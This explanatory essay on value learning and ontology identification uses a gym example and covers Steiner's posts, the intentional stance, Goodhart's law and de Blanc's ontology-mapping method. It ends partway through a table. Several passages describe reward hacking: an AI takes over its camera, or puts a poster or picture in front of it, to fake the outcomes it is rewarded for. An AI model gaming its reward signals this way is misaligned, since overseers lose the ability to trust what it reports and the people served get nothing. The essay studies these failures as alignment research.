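# How an AI's world-model must represent human concepts such as "gym" to capture what a person wants

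## What it means for an AI to see that someone wants to go to the gym

People state their wants in human terms, such as a quiet flat, a strawberry or an hour at the gym. An AI meant to help them uses a model of the world to predict what will happen next, but this model may not contain flats, strawberries or gyms. Connecting human terms to the AI's model is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

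In a forum post of 4 October 2019, Charlie Steiner, who writes on alignment, gives the example of wanting to go to the gym. A machine with good enough sensors might describe the whole scene, including Steiner, as atoms in motion. It should look at those atoms and see "Charlie wants to go to the gym", although nothing in physics corresponds to wanting or to gyms. An earlier post, of 27 July 2019, makes much the same point about a person who wants to eat a strawberry.

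A world-model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen. Given where everyone on Steiner's street is at six in the evening, it might predict where each of them will be at seven. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a model uses to describe the world. A street map's ontology contains roads, junctions and addresses, while that of a physicist's simulation of the same street contains particles and forces. Steiner calls the world-model that an AI uses to predict the world as well as it can its "native ontology", which can be confusing because the phrase names the model after the terms it is written in. An abstracted ontology is a coarser description of the same world that includes people, their wants and the objects of those wants, so the sentence about the gym belongs to a description of this kind.

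Value learning aims to get an AI to infer what people want from evidence about them. In Steiner's case, the evidence might be his calendar, his movements and what he says. What he wants is a latent variable, meaning that the AI infers it but never observes it directly, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Some designs express the result as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. An evening at the gym might get 1 and an evening on the sofa 0. That rule is easy to write, but a machine can apply it only if it can already sort evenings into those two kinds.

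People easily overlook this requirement because they sort things into categories without noticing. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, an essay on how people imagine programming an AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) retells a story about a student who had to write a program that would scale an oatmeal cookie recipe to the number of guests. The student's first line told the computer to preheat the oven, which meant nothing to the computer. Yudkowsky argues that people wrongly imagine a little ghost inside the machine that reads instructions and sees whatever is obvious. A system's ability to recognise an oven or a gym has to come from its code, or from how the code processes the data it receives.

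### The intentional stance

Steiner borrows his account of the coarser description from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett's standard illustration, a computer that plays chess. Someone taking the physical stance would predict its next move from the laws of nature and the exact state of the machine. That would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. Someone taking the design stance needs only to know the program and assume that nothing breaks. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what a good move would be, given the information the computer has about the game, and expects that move.

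The same approach works on a man with a gym bag. If he wants to train and believes that the gym closes at nine, we can predict that he will leave the house by half past seven without knowing anything about his physiology. Dennett also offered rough rules for working out a system's beliefs and desires, which Stich sets out. We credit the system with the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then expect it to act rationally on them. Stich thinks that these rules rely too heavily on ideal rationality and proposes to do without it. A gym member who pays every month but stays at home shows why one might agree with Stich. If we assumed that the man acts rationally, we would have to conclude that he does not want to go, though he may well want to.

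On Dennett's view, when we ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing, we make no claim about its inner workings. Stich repeats Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, which both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a quite different computation. The three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, and the same list of wants predicts what each will do. So an observer who sees an AI talk and act as though it had the concept of a gym learns about its behaviour, but rather little about what its world-model contains.

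Much recent discussion applies the intentional stance to machines. The essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends it as the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Steiner instead wants an AI that takes the stance towards people. He calls this the artificial intentional stance and describes it as the framework between raw sensory data and reasoning about humans who want things.

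### An invented world of 1,024 states

A toy world described completely by ten yes/no facts makes the relation between the two descriptions exact. Three of the facts are that Charlie is inside a certain building, that the building holds training equipment, and that Charlie is exerting himself. The other seven concern things like the rain, the colour of a towel by the door, and whether the bus is late. Any combination can occur, so the world has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. An AI whose native ontology consists of these ten variables could perfectly predict the next state from the current one.

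"Charlie is training at the gym" requires a yes to the three facts about Charlie and the building and leaves the remaining seven open. It therefore holds in 2^7 = 128 states, an eighth of the total. An abstraction map is a rule that assigns each detailed state of the world a coarser label. With a state written as s = (s1, s2, ..., s10), using 1 for yes and 0 for no, the map for this case is:

f(s) = "training at the gym" if s1 = s2 = s3 = 1

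f(s) = "not training at the gym" otherwise

The first line covers 128 states and the second covers 896.

Charlie's preference depends only on the label, which records whether he trains. He doesn't care whether the towel is blue, the rain is falling or the bus is late. Written over detailed states, his utility function u is a table with 1,024 entries, but it reduces to u(s) = v(f(s)), where f gives the label for each state and v has two entries, 1 for training and 0 for not training. Once the AI has f, it needs to store only those two values to represent the preference. An AI without f that aimed for one exact state, such as the one it recorded last Tuesday, would also try to keep the towel blue and the rain falling.

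The sentence also contains the word "go", which describes a change. Two successive moments of the toy world have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. In 896 × 128 = 114,688 of these, Charlie is not training at the first moment but is training at the second. Steiner says that a utility function for human wants would have to cover whole histories of the world, because human abstractions often involve duration and change.

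The AI does not need f to predict the ten variables perfectly. There are 2^1,024 ways to give each state one of two labels, a number with 309 digits, and the perfect predictor is compatible with all of them. Nearly all of these labelings would make no sense to a person, but some are similar to f. For example, "Charlie is inside the building" covers 512 states, including every state in which he trains there. A predictor with less memory might need to group states in order to predict at all, which would limit the groupings it could use. Much of the dispute is about how far that limit would push it towards human groupings.

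The toy world is also easier than a real one, because its variables are already facts that a person would mention. Suppose the AI replaced "Charlie is inside the building" with a variable that is yes when either Charlie is inside or it is raining, but not both. Suppose it re-coded the equipment and the exertion in the same way, pairing each with a different one of the seven irrelevant facts, and kept those seven as they were. The old facts still follow from the new ones, so the AI predicts exactly as well as before. Training at the gym still covers 128 states, but the label now depends on six variables instead of three, and no single variable shows whether Charlie is inside. Nobody chooses the internal variables of a trained neural network by hand, so its model may look more like the re-coded world than the original.

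### Forty trips to one address

Charlie's behaviour may not settle which label he cares about. In another invented case, the AI records forty evening trips over a few months, all to the same address. It considers three things Charlie might want: to be at that address, to be at a place with equipment where he can train, or to have a raised heart rate.

As long as the equipment stays where it is, all three accounts predict trips to the same building. If each account gives every trip the same probability, p, then forty evenings of trips have probability p^40 under all three. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, multiplies each account's starting probability by the probability it gave to the evidence. Since that factor is the same for all three, it cancels, and the AI's odds among the accounts stay where they began. More trips of the same kind would not change them.

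Then the owner moves the equipment to another street. Charlie should keep going to the old building, which is now empty, if he wants to be at that address, but he should go to the new street if he wants to use the equipment. He could raise his heart rate in either place, or on a run through the park. If the probability that he goes to the new street is 0.9 on the equipment account and 0.01 on the address account, a single trip there multiplies the odds in favor of the equipment account by 90.

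An assistant may have to act before it sees that trip. If it has settled on the address, it orders a taxi to the empty building. If it has settled on the heart rate, it might suggest strong coffee. More varied evidence helps, and so does asking Charlie, but any finite record fits some labels that differ on the next case. A hotel room with a rowing machine, or a gym that has sold its weights, may or may not count as a gym for his purposes. A friend of Charlie's would guess right about most of these cases without having seen any of them, because the friend already groups things much as Charlie does.

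### Having the concept, finding it and being moved by it

Arguments about cases like this one tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether the AI has the concept of a gym at all. If it does, something in its world-model keeps track of gyms, and follows the equipment to the new street instead of staying with the old address. Correct predictions across many varied cases are evidence that the AI has the concept, but not proof, because, as Sally illustrates, very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

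Another question is whether anyone can find the concept and use it. A model might track gyms through a combination of variables as awkward as those of the re-coded world, and its builders might not know where to look. Researchers can look for the concept with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the internal activity of a larger one. Steiner allows for two ways of getting at "what the humans want" inside an AI. Builders who know the abstraction's format and its place in memory can use it directly, and others have to reach it through questions and examples.

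An AI could represent what a person wants without being motivated by it. A burglar, for example, may know that Charlie wants to train on Tuesdays and use this to predict when the house will be empty. The burglar has the relevant concept but gives no weight to what Charlie wants. Steiner accordingly insists that a model of humans is no good unless it affects the AI's planning or motivation. Yudkowsky's warning about the ghost also applies here, because a disposition to serve Charlie's wants needs a cause in the system, as does the ability to recognise them.

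An AI can fail on these questions in different combinations. The assistant that orders a taxi to the empty building is trying to help but lacks the concept of a gym. The burglar understands the concept but isn't trying to help, so recognizing gyms better would only make him more effective at burglary.

There are five competing views on where the human concepts should come from. Steiner thinks the AI must model the person's whole world as the person does, including the gym, and must learn to do so with information from people. Others start from ontology mismatch, where someone states a goal in one ontology and the system that must pursue it uses another, and they look for a way to translate the goal into the AI's own model. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) expects most human concepts to have faithful translations in a strong AI's ontology. He thinks many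 of them are natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, which Steiner discusses in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, ties each simple preference to the model of the world that the person was using at the time, so the AI has to infer that model along with the goal. The fifth view is that training on human text already supplies the concepts, since the people who wrote the text were using them.

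## The view that the AI must model the person's whole world as the person does

Steiner, who has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and works independently on value learning, started out with a simpler hope. He wanted to extract a compact object from people, something like a utility function, and plug it into an AI that would do the planning separately. In *The AI is the model*, the October 2019 post that contains the gym example, he explains why he gave up on this. Read together with his post of July 2019, it gives an argument in six steps:

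1. Charlie has wants only in a description coarser than that of physics.
2. What he wants belongs to the coarser description as well. When he wants to go to the gym, there is no exact arrangement of atoms that he wants.
3. If builders add a model of Charlie as an agent to an otherwise physical world-model, his wants have nothing to be about. The AI also needs "go" and "gym", at a level of description that fits its model of him.
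4. The same holds for everything else that figures in his plans, so the AI needs a model of the whole world as Charlie deals with it.
5. Training the AI to predict well does not single out this model, because other models predict as well or better. The AI has to learn it from people.
6. Charlie's values make sense only in the terms of this model, so nobody can lift them out and hand them to a separate planner.

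### Why a model of the person is not enough

Steiner thinks the intentional stance spreads from a person to everything the person deals with, which he summarizes in October as "abstraction is contagious". When we think about someone who wants a strawberry, we think of the strawberry as something a person might buy, pick or eat, rather than in terms of its biochemistry. He therefore thinks it would fail to train the AI to model the world as well as it can and then add rules for treating one object in that world as an agent with desires.

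Suppose the builders of the AI in the world of ten yes/no facts give it a slot labelled "Charlie wants X". If X has to be an exact state, every candidate is wrong, since Charlie would be equally happy with any state in which he trains. If X can be any set of states, the right answer is among the candidates, but there are 2^1,024 of them, and a huge number fit Charlie's forty trips to one address equally well. Labelling the slot with Charlie's name doesn't narrow them down, so the AI still needs the abstraction map.

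Builders might supply such maps one at a time, starting with gyms and strawberries. A short list would probably be enough for an assistant that only orders taxis, which is consistent with Steiner's argument. The list grows quickly if the assistant has to help with more of Charlie's life. His plan to train on Tuesday involves a membership, a bad night's sleep and a friend who expects him at seven, and each of these involves further things that a physical description would not include. The argument for modelling his whole world is therefore strongest for an AI that is supposed to help with anything.

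### The tick and the thief

Steiner calls this world the person's umwelt, the biologist Jakob Johann von Uexküll's term for the world as an organism models it. Organisms that share an environment can model it quite differently, because each species evolved to model what it needs to survive and reproduce. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and warm-blooded mammals, which it recognises by a certain smell and body temperature rather than by sight. A warm decoy with the right smell would presumably count as a mammal to the tick, so anyone who wants to know what the tick is after has to use the tick's category of mammal rather than a zoologist's.

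Charlie Steiner also says that the AI needs an abstraction of the gym because the gym is part of his own inner world and his plans refer to it. A hotel room with a rowing machine may be listed as a gym in an insurer's database but not be one in his umwelt, the world as he experiences it.

The July post uses a related idea from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who called the actions that a thing makes possible its affordances. Most people who see a door think of opening or locking it, but an experienced thief may think of ways around it, and so has a different intuitive model of the same door. Steiner concludes that the AI must model the world in terms of its affordances for the human. Its affordances for the AI may be very different. A delivery robot, for example, might model the gym as an address with a loading bay.

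Charlie's umwelt also contains mistakes. If he believes that the gym closes at nine and it closes at eight, an AI that relied only on his picture of the world would send him there after it had closed. The AI has to keep its own, more accurate model to predict what will happen, and use Charlie's to work out what he is trying to do. Steiner's view therefore requires the AI to move between two models of the same world.

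### The trouble with treating the source of the data as a person

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a design for value learning that seems to avoid much of this. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an AI observes a person's behaviour and looks for the goal that would explain it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) spells out the assumption behind this method, that people act effectively to get what they want. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and an AI are both scored by the person's utility function. Only the person knows that function, so the AI has to learn it by watching the person, who may choose actions that teach the AI. The designers fix in advance how the AI models the person, usually as a planner who makes random mistakes, but makes bad ones less often than small ones. In this model, the person picks option a with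 a probability proportional to e^(βu(a)), where u(a) is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks well. If β is 2, an evening at the gym is worth 1 and an evening on the sofa is worth 0, Charlie goes to the gym on 88 per cent of evenings.

Steiner objects that the design assumes an agent produces the data the AI receives through a channel such as a camera or a calendar. The whole universe produces that data, and an AI that can model only part of the universe may not pick out the part that is a human being. Suppose Charlie's calendar also fills up with entries from his employer and reminders from the gym's marketing department. The AI might fit a single agent to all of this and infer that it wants discounted memberships and fewer meetings. That agent would account for the calendar reasonably well but describe Charlie poorly. Programmers can tell the AI which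 body is his, but they still have to explain which calendar entries express what he wants, and that again requires describing his world in his terms. The published examples of the method used tiny grid worlds, where the programmers could mark the human on the grid.

The fixed model causes trouble even if the AI finds the right person. If Charlie goes to the gym one evening in ten, the formula with β = 2 implies that he values the sofa about 1.1 more than the gym. But he might say that he wants to go and keeps failing to. Steiner remarks that this model of random error poorly matches how people think about their own mistakes.

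### Why better prediction does not pick out the human model

Steiner defines an AI's native ontology as the one it ends up with when trained purely to predict. He wants the AI to have a different model of people, so predictive accuracy cannot be the test for it. In an example from his later posts, people press a "like" button when they approve of an outcome, and an AI learns what is good by predicting the presses. With a perfect model of the world, it would learn that good outcomes are whatever gets people to press the button, including a pretty picture held in front of the camera they are looking through. An AI that treats people as fallible agents may predict the presses slightly less well, but it can represent the difference between a good outcome and one that people merely labelled good.

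Steiner also doubts that limited resources would push an AI towards the human model. The argument that they would is that human brains are small and the intentional stance takes little computation, so any predictor with tight limits might arrive at it. Steiner points out that the psychological models people use have changed over history, so even human brains did not settle on a single solution, and he infers that an AI would have at least that much leeway. For the same reason, he resists the idea that good predictors converge on human concepts. His historical evidence is rather weak, though. People have explained behaviour by humours, demons and repressed memories, but all these accounts include people who want things, and all could explain someone going to a gym without much difficulty.

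Steiner suggested in a forum exchange that a model might divide the role of "wants" among several parts that sometimes conflict. Such a model could reproduce everything people say about wanting without any component that stands for a want. Another user replied with a reason to expect more convergence. We can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player without being able to predict any of his moves. This prediction takes little computation because it relies on what he wants and how good he is, while a mechanical model of his thinking would have to play as well as he does. Kasparov's case is good evidence that a limited predictor will use something like goals. It is weaker evidence about whether the predictor will divide those goals as he does, since "winning at chess" has a precise definition and most of what people want does not.

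It is also hard to decide how much detail the model should include. Steiner wants a model that captures what is important about people but still describes them in terms of beliefs and desires. If it leaves out too much, it fits behaviour badly. For example, an AI that learns values from questionnaires will go wrong if people unknowingly use the rating scale inconsistently, which it could only learn from other data. A model with too much detail predicts correctly, but no part of it can be identified as the person's desires. Neither accuracy nor economy determines the right level of detail, so he concludes that the AI needs information from humans about humans.

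### Why the values do not come out as a separate object

Steiner grants that an AI that understood people completely could perhaps write down what they want as a utility function over whole histories of the world and discard the rest of what it knew about them, but he thinks the function would be too large to build or use. Even in the toy world, an evening of sixty one-minute steps has 1,024^60 possible histories, or about 4 × 10^180, and no computer could store a table with an entry for each.

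A much shorter version exists, because Charlie cares only about the minutes he spends training. The AI can apply the abstraction map to each moment, count the minutes labelled "training" and look up the value of that total in a list of sixty-one numbers. But the list is useless without the map. For a real person, the map covers everything the person cares about, and Steiner says the compressed version is more or less the entire AI. Each time a planner considers a new course of action, it must consult the abstract model to find out what the action would mean to Charlie.

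This shows that values depend on a model of the person's world. It does not quite show that the planner must merge with that model, since a planner could query a separate module. Steiner replies that builders may well train the whole system at once, so that all its parts adapt to one another. That is a prediction about engineering, and builders who wanted separate parts could train them separately.

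Steiner has another reason, which does not depend on how the AI is trained. Talking to people may teach an AI more than new facts about their preferences. Charlie might say, "Don't count anything I do after midnight as what I want." This would change how the AI infers what he wants, and other remarks might change how it makes decisions in general. If people's preferences can affect any part of the AI, then no single part contains them all. Steiner draws on Yudkowsky's line in *Ghosts in the Machine* that one builds the conscience and the conscience is the AI, and concludes that the whole AI is the "human values" object.

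*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* also criticises simple utility functions, but is more optimistic than he is about what could replace them. It argues that human values have a generative rational structure, so an AI could infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If Charlie trains to protect a bad back, for example, he probably also values a decent chair. To the extent that this works, an AI could store a few values and derive many more from them. It would still need to know what Charlie means by "back" and "chair", so this would shorten its list of values but not reduce its model of his world.

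### Many models of one person

Steiner takes the view much further in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts that he began in August 2021 and later rewrote. Goodhart's law is the observation that when people optimise for a measure, it tends to become a worse guide to what they wanted it to measure. A short test may be a good sign of how much pupils know until schools start teaching only the questions on the test. Writers on alignment often apply this to value learning. They suppose that a person has true values V and that the AI has learned a slightly different function U. If the AI pushes U very high, they expect the resulting world to be bad by V.

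Steiner thinks no such V exists. To get values from a person, someone has to choose which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend the answers to new situations. Different choices give different values, though often the difference doesn't matter. When trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool, the dolphins hoarded litter and tore it into small pieces. Under every sensible model of the trainers, they wanted a clean pool. But one observer may say that a reluctant heroin addict wants the drug and another that he doesn't, even though they agree on all the data.

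Steiner suggests, as a starting point for comparing models, counting the bits a model saves in predicting a person and subtracting the bits needed to state it. A model in which Charlie wants to train might save 300 bits over a year and take 40 to state, for a net score of 260. Besides scoring well, the model has to treat Charlie as an agent with human limits, which Steiner has no exact definition of, and it should be one that Charlie would accept. Steiner uses the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about how others should infer and combine one's preferences, and his slogan is to "model humans how they want to be modeled".

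His example of why an AI would need them is someone who likes dancing and the taste of sugar. These likings belong to different models. Dancing, like taking the bus, is one of the chunks that make up a day, while the taste of sugar is a sensation that lasts a few seconds. An AI that compared the two second by second might advise the person to give up dancing and stay at home eating sugar. The AI would be right about each liking, but almost everybody would object to how it weighed them.

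Steven Byrnes, who studies the mechanisms behind human motivation, suggested that talking about models was unnecessary. One could say instead that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone facing a runaway trolley wants to save lives and also wants not to kill. Steiner accepted this wording, but not Byrnes's associated picture of a person as a committee of inner agents. He imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models, most of which don't bargain with one another, just as several models of a thermostat can differ without the thermostat having any internal conflict.

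The two vocabularies are equivalent for the trolley, but they differ in where to look for an answer when preferences conflict. If the conflict lies in the person's brain, neuroscience might show how the brain resolves it. Steiner holds that even the exact state of a brain allows different inferences about what the person wants. He may be right, but a good account of motivation could still rule out many of the ten thousand models, and his argument gives no estimate of how many would be left.

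A blunter objection is that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI serves that person, and the alignment problem disappears. Steiner answers by comparing models of the person with one another instead of with V. An AI that does something bad according to every reasonable model of Charlie has plainly failed him. Goodhart's law survives in a modified form, in which pushing the world to an extreme according to one interpretation of someone's values is often bad according to the others. This approach handles disasters well, but when reasonable models disagree about a choice, whether the AI has served the person depends entirely on the meta-preferences.

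### Ten models of a meal

Steiner ended his July post by asking whether you would trust an AI with a good model of you to design a completely new environment that it thought you would enjoy. His later answer is that such a model has what he calls a domain of validity. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well at speeds far below that of light and fails near it. Similarly, a model of someone's preferences works in situations where it broadly agrees with other reasonable models of that person, and we should trust it less the more they disagree.

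He illustrates this with an AI that has ten models of a person's taste in food, each of which scores meals out of ten. Nine models give a strange new meal 2, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The mean is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8, while the median is 2. Suppose there is also a familiar meal that all ten models score at 8. Which meal the AI serves depends on how it combines the scores:

| Rule for combining the ten scores | Familiar meal | Strange meal |
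|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 101.8 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 8 | 2 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 8 | −197.6 |

Only the mean favours the strange meal, but taking the mean is a respectable method. *Value Learning*, the forum's reference entry on the subject, describes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions and acts on the expected value. With equal probabilities for the ten models, such an agent would serve the strange meal. Steiner agrees that averaging would be correct if one of the ten were the true model and the AI didn't know which. But he thinks there is no true model, so the choice of rule depends on what people want. He thinks they would rather not have one model of them return ecstasy while the others return confusion, so he favours rules that give more weight to the pessimistic models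 or penalise disagreement between models.

Even someone who firmly believed in a single true model, and so didn't share Steiner's reason for caution, could distrust a score of 1,000 on a scale of ten. Averaging scores across models also assumes that a point on one model's scale is worth the same as a point on another's, and Steiner calls comparing preferences across models an open problem.

The median is not especially cautious either. Suppose six models give a third meal 9 and four give it 0, because only those four include the diner's allergy. The median is 9, which beats the familiar meal, while the mean is 5.4 and the lowest score is 0. Going by the lowest score protects the diner here, but with enough models, almost any new dish will score low on at least one, so the AI will almost never serve anything new. A commenter on the sequence raised the same problem on a larger scale. The future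 differs from the past, and if we want AI to invent new technologies, every available option will sometimes lie outside the domain of validity.

### Choosing the model by the preferences it infers

The AI needs a model of Charlie to infer his preferences, but it is also supposed to use those preferences to choose the model. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner concedes that this is self-referential but says he finds it acceptable.

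The gym member who stays at home illustrates the loop. Under a model that takes his behaviour at face value, he prefers the sofa. Under another, which treats his evenings at home as lapses, he wants to train. When the AI asks him, he says that he wants to go and would like the AI to see his evenings on the sofa as weakness. If the AI is using the second model, it takes his answer as a sincere meta-preference that supports that model. If it is using the face-value model, it takes his answer as something people say to look good, and has no reason to change. If P(M) is the set of preferences that the AI infers under model M, and g picks the model that those preferences favour, then the AI is looking for a model with g(P(M)) = M. Both models satisfy the equation, so the AI will keep whichever it had at the start.

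Steiner acknowledges that where a value learner ends up depends on where it begins. He adds that no design could avoid this entirely, because something has to specify that the AI should learn the values of people rather than, say, those of evolution. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a starting point free of assumptions, but it doesn't resolve the case of the man on the sofa. That would require either better evidence about him or a decision by the builders about which kinds of statement to believe. Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how simple the starting state can be and what kinds of feedback the AI will need from people.

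The proposal has no formal version either. When a reader asked whether the sequence contained one, Steiner said that it didn't, and that writing one down would mean leaving the hard problems hidden in parameters, such as a measure of how agent-like a model is and a function that compares plans stated in different ontologies. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes some progress on the agent-like part by setting out mathematically when we may attribute goals and beliefs to a system. It also defines a way of updating them, called value-laden filtering. Attributing beliefs that update this way is always permissible for a system with unlimited cognition, but only sometimes for one with limited cognition, like Charlie. A theory of permissible attributions could shorten the list of candidate models, but Charlie would still have to say which of the remaining ones he recognised himself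 in.

The later posts also loosen the 2019 position on planning. Steiner now allows that the AI's most accurate model, which is best for planning, may differ from its most human-centred one, which is best for saying what people want. He adds that the structure people prefer could "live inside" the accurate model. He leaves open whether an AI should plan with the value-laden models or only in its native ontology.

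## The view that the goal must be translated into the AI's own model

On the translation view, an AI predicts and plans with whatever model works best, and only the goal has to be restated in that model's terms. In the world of ten yes/no facts, the abstraction map f translated Charlie's wish in this way. Writing f down was easy because the world was invented. The builders of a real AI would need a procedure for finding f, preferably one that still works after the AI changes its model.

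This view requires less of the AI than Steiner's does. The AI would need counterparts in its own model for the things its goal refers to, but could otherwise ignore how Charlie sees the world.

### A machine for making diamonds

The standard example is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky founded, uses this example because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine has unlimited computing power, so practical limits don't matter. Its builders can still go wrong, because they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of or how the machine's model represents it. The ontology identification problem is how to find the right things in the model anyway.

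Suppose an AI's builders know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the code 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose list consists of exactly four other 6s. Then experiments show that atoms have parts. A chemist who loved diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and their electrons, and would still love diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem.

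The AI can't take this step if its builders let it consider only universes of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the new experiments contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It is hard to say what it would then do in our universe.

The builders could avoid this by letting the AI consider every computer program that might be producing its sensory data, as in AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. The program that predicted best might well represent diamonds in some form, but no general rule exists for finding them in an arbitrary program. The builders can interpret only the program's output, which is a prediction of what the camera will show. If they reward the AI for pictures of diamonds, it gets the most reward by taking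 control of the camera and showing itself such pictures. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pictures of Charlie on a treadmill could put a poster of that scene in front of the camera.

One possible remedy is to restrict the AI to models written in a language that people know how to search. A program could then find diamond by looking for something with six protons, six neutrons and six electrons that bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, and could repeat the search whenever the model changed. Or it could look for whatever causes the pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. This would exclude a poster of a diamond, as long as the search traced the pictures back to the stone and didn't stop at the printer.

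Both methods leave borderline cases unresolved. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so a strict reading of the description excludes it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, so translating a goal can involve a decision about values. The AI could ask its programmers about such cases, but "programmer" is also a term from the old model and may need translating too.

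A commenter on the article objected that the problem arises only because the builders in the example wrote their definition of diamond directly into a hand-made model, which hardly anyone would do with a real AI. An AI that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to work it out again under new physics. People's concept of gold similarly survived the discovery of protons. This is a strong objection to hand-written definitions, but it assumes that the AI learned the right concept and that its goal still refers to that concept after the model changes.

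An AI's model can also change for more ordinary reasons than new physics. An AI with limited computing power would think about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered quarks. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, thought that this was not yet a practical problem, since programmers could step in by hand. Agents that build their own ontologies now exist. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where an agent must learn how unfamiliar environments work by acting in them. The agent starts with a list of possible actions but no information about their effects, and infers the types of object, the rules by which they change and the goal. It also keeps a natural-language description of its ontology, which programmers can read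 much more easily than a neural network's internal variables.

### A corridor with an extra place

Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem. The procedure that de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes has four steps:

1. Write both ontologies as finite models. Each has a list of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of each next state from each present one. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model is O0 and the new one O1, and both have the same actions and sensors.
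2. Look for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones. It goes in this direction because the utility function U exists only on the old states. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.
3. Look also for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Choose the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible.
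4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ. In symbols, the new utility function is U∘φ.

The third step needs a measure of how well the simulation works. To test the old model, the procedure translates a new state into old terms, lets the old model predict the effect of an action and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with the new model's own prediction. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the approximation gets worse. The maps should minimise

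Σx D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹T0^xφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σx D(T0^x ‖ φT1^xφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra φ⁻¹ in front of A0 and an extra φ in front of A1. These must be mistakes, because φ and φ⁻¹ apply to states, but A0φ and A1φ⁻¹ already give sensor readings. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and the best result of ten runs was this:

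| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But this is an easy case, because the agent can observe when it has reached its goal, and both models include that observation. The movements match less well. For a step to the right from the middle place, multiplying out de Blanc's matrices gives a translated probability of only 0.36 for place 4, where the agent actually ends up, and 0.50 for place 5.

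Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at the third of the four places. The same map would give the five new places utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to place 4. In the old corridor, the third place was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the new one, place 4 is one step from the right end and place 3 is two steps from the left. The procedure favours place 4 because of how the movements match up, and does not take into account why the agent wanted the third place.

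A more general difficulty follows from de Blanc's requirement that φ depend only on the structure of the two models. Suppose an attendant at Charlie's gym sends him at random to one of two basement rooms, which look alike and have the same exits. He cares only about one of them, because he used to train there with his father. A map that swaps the two rooms gets the same score as one that matches them correctly, so the procedure may attach his wish to the wrong room. Matching the dynamics can therefore lose a distinction that someone cares about if it doesn't affect predictions.

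De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change or when two models divide time differently.

### What a gym score of 0.6 means

An invented case shows what the average in de Blanc's last step can hide. An AI's old model divides places into "gym", with utility 1, and "not gym", with utility 0. Its new model has three kinds of place, and the AI has found these probabilities:

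| Kind of place in the new model | Probability of "gym" | Probability of "not gym" | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hotel room with a rowing machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Park with exercise bars | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

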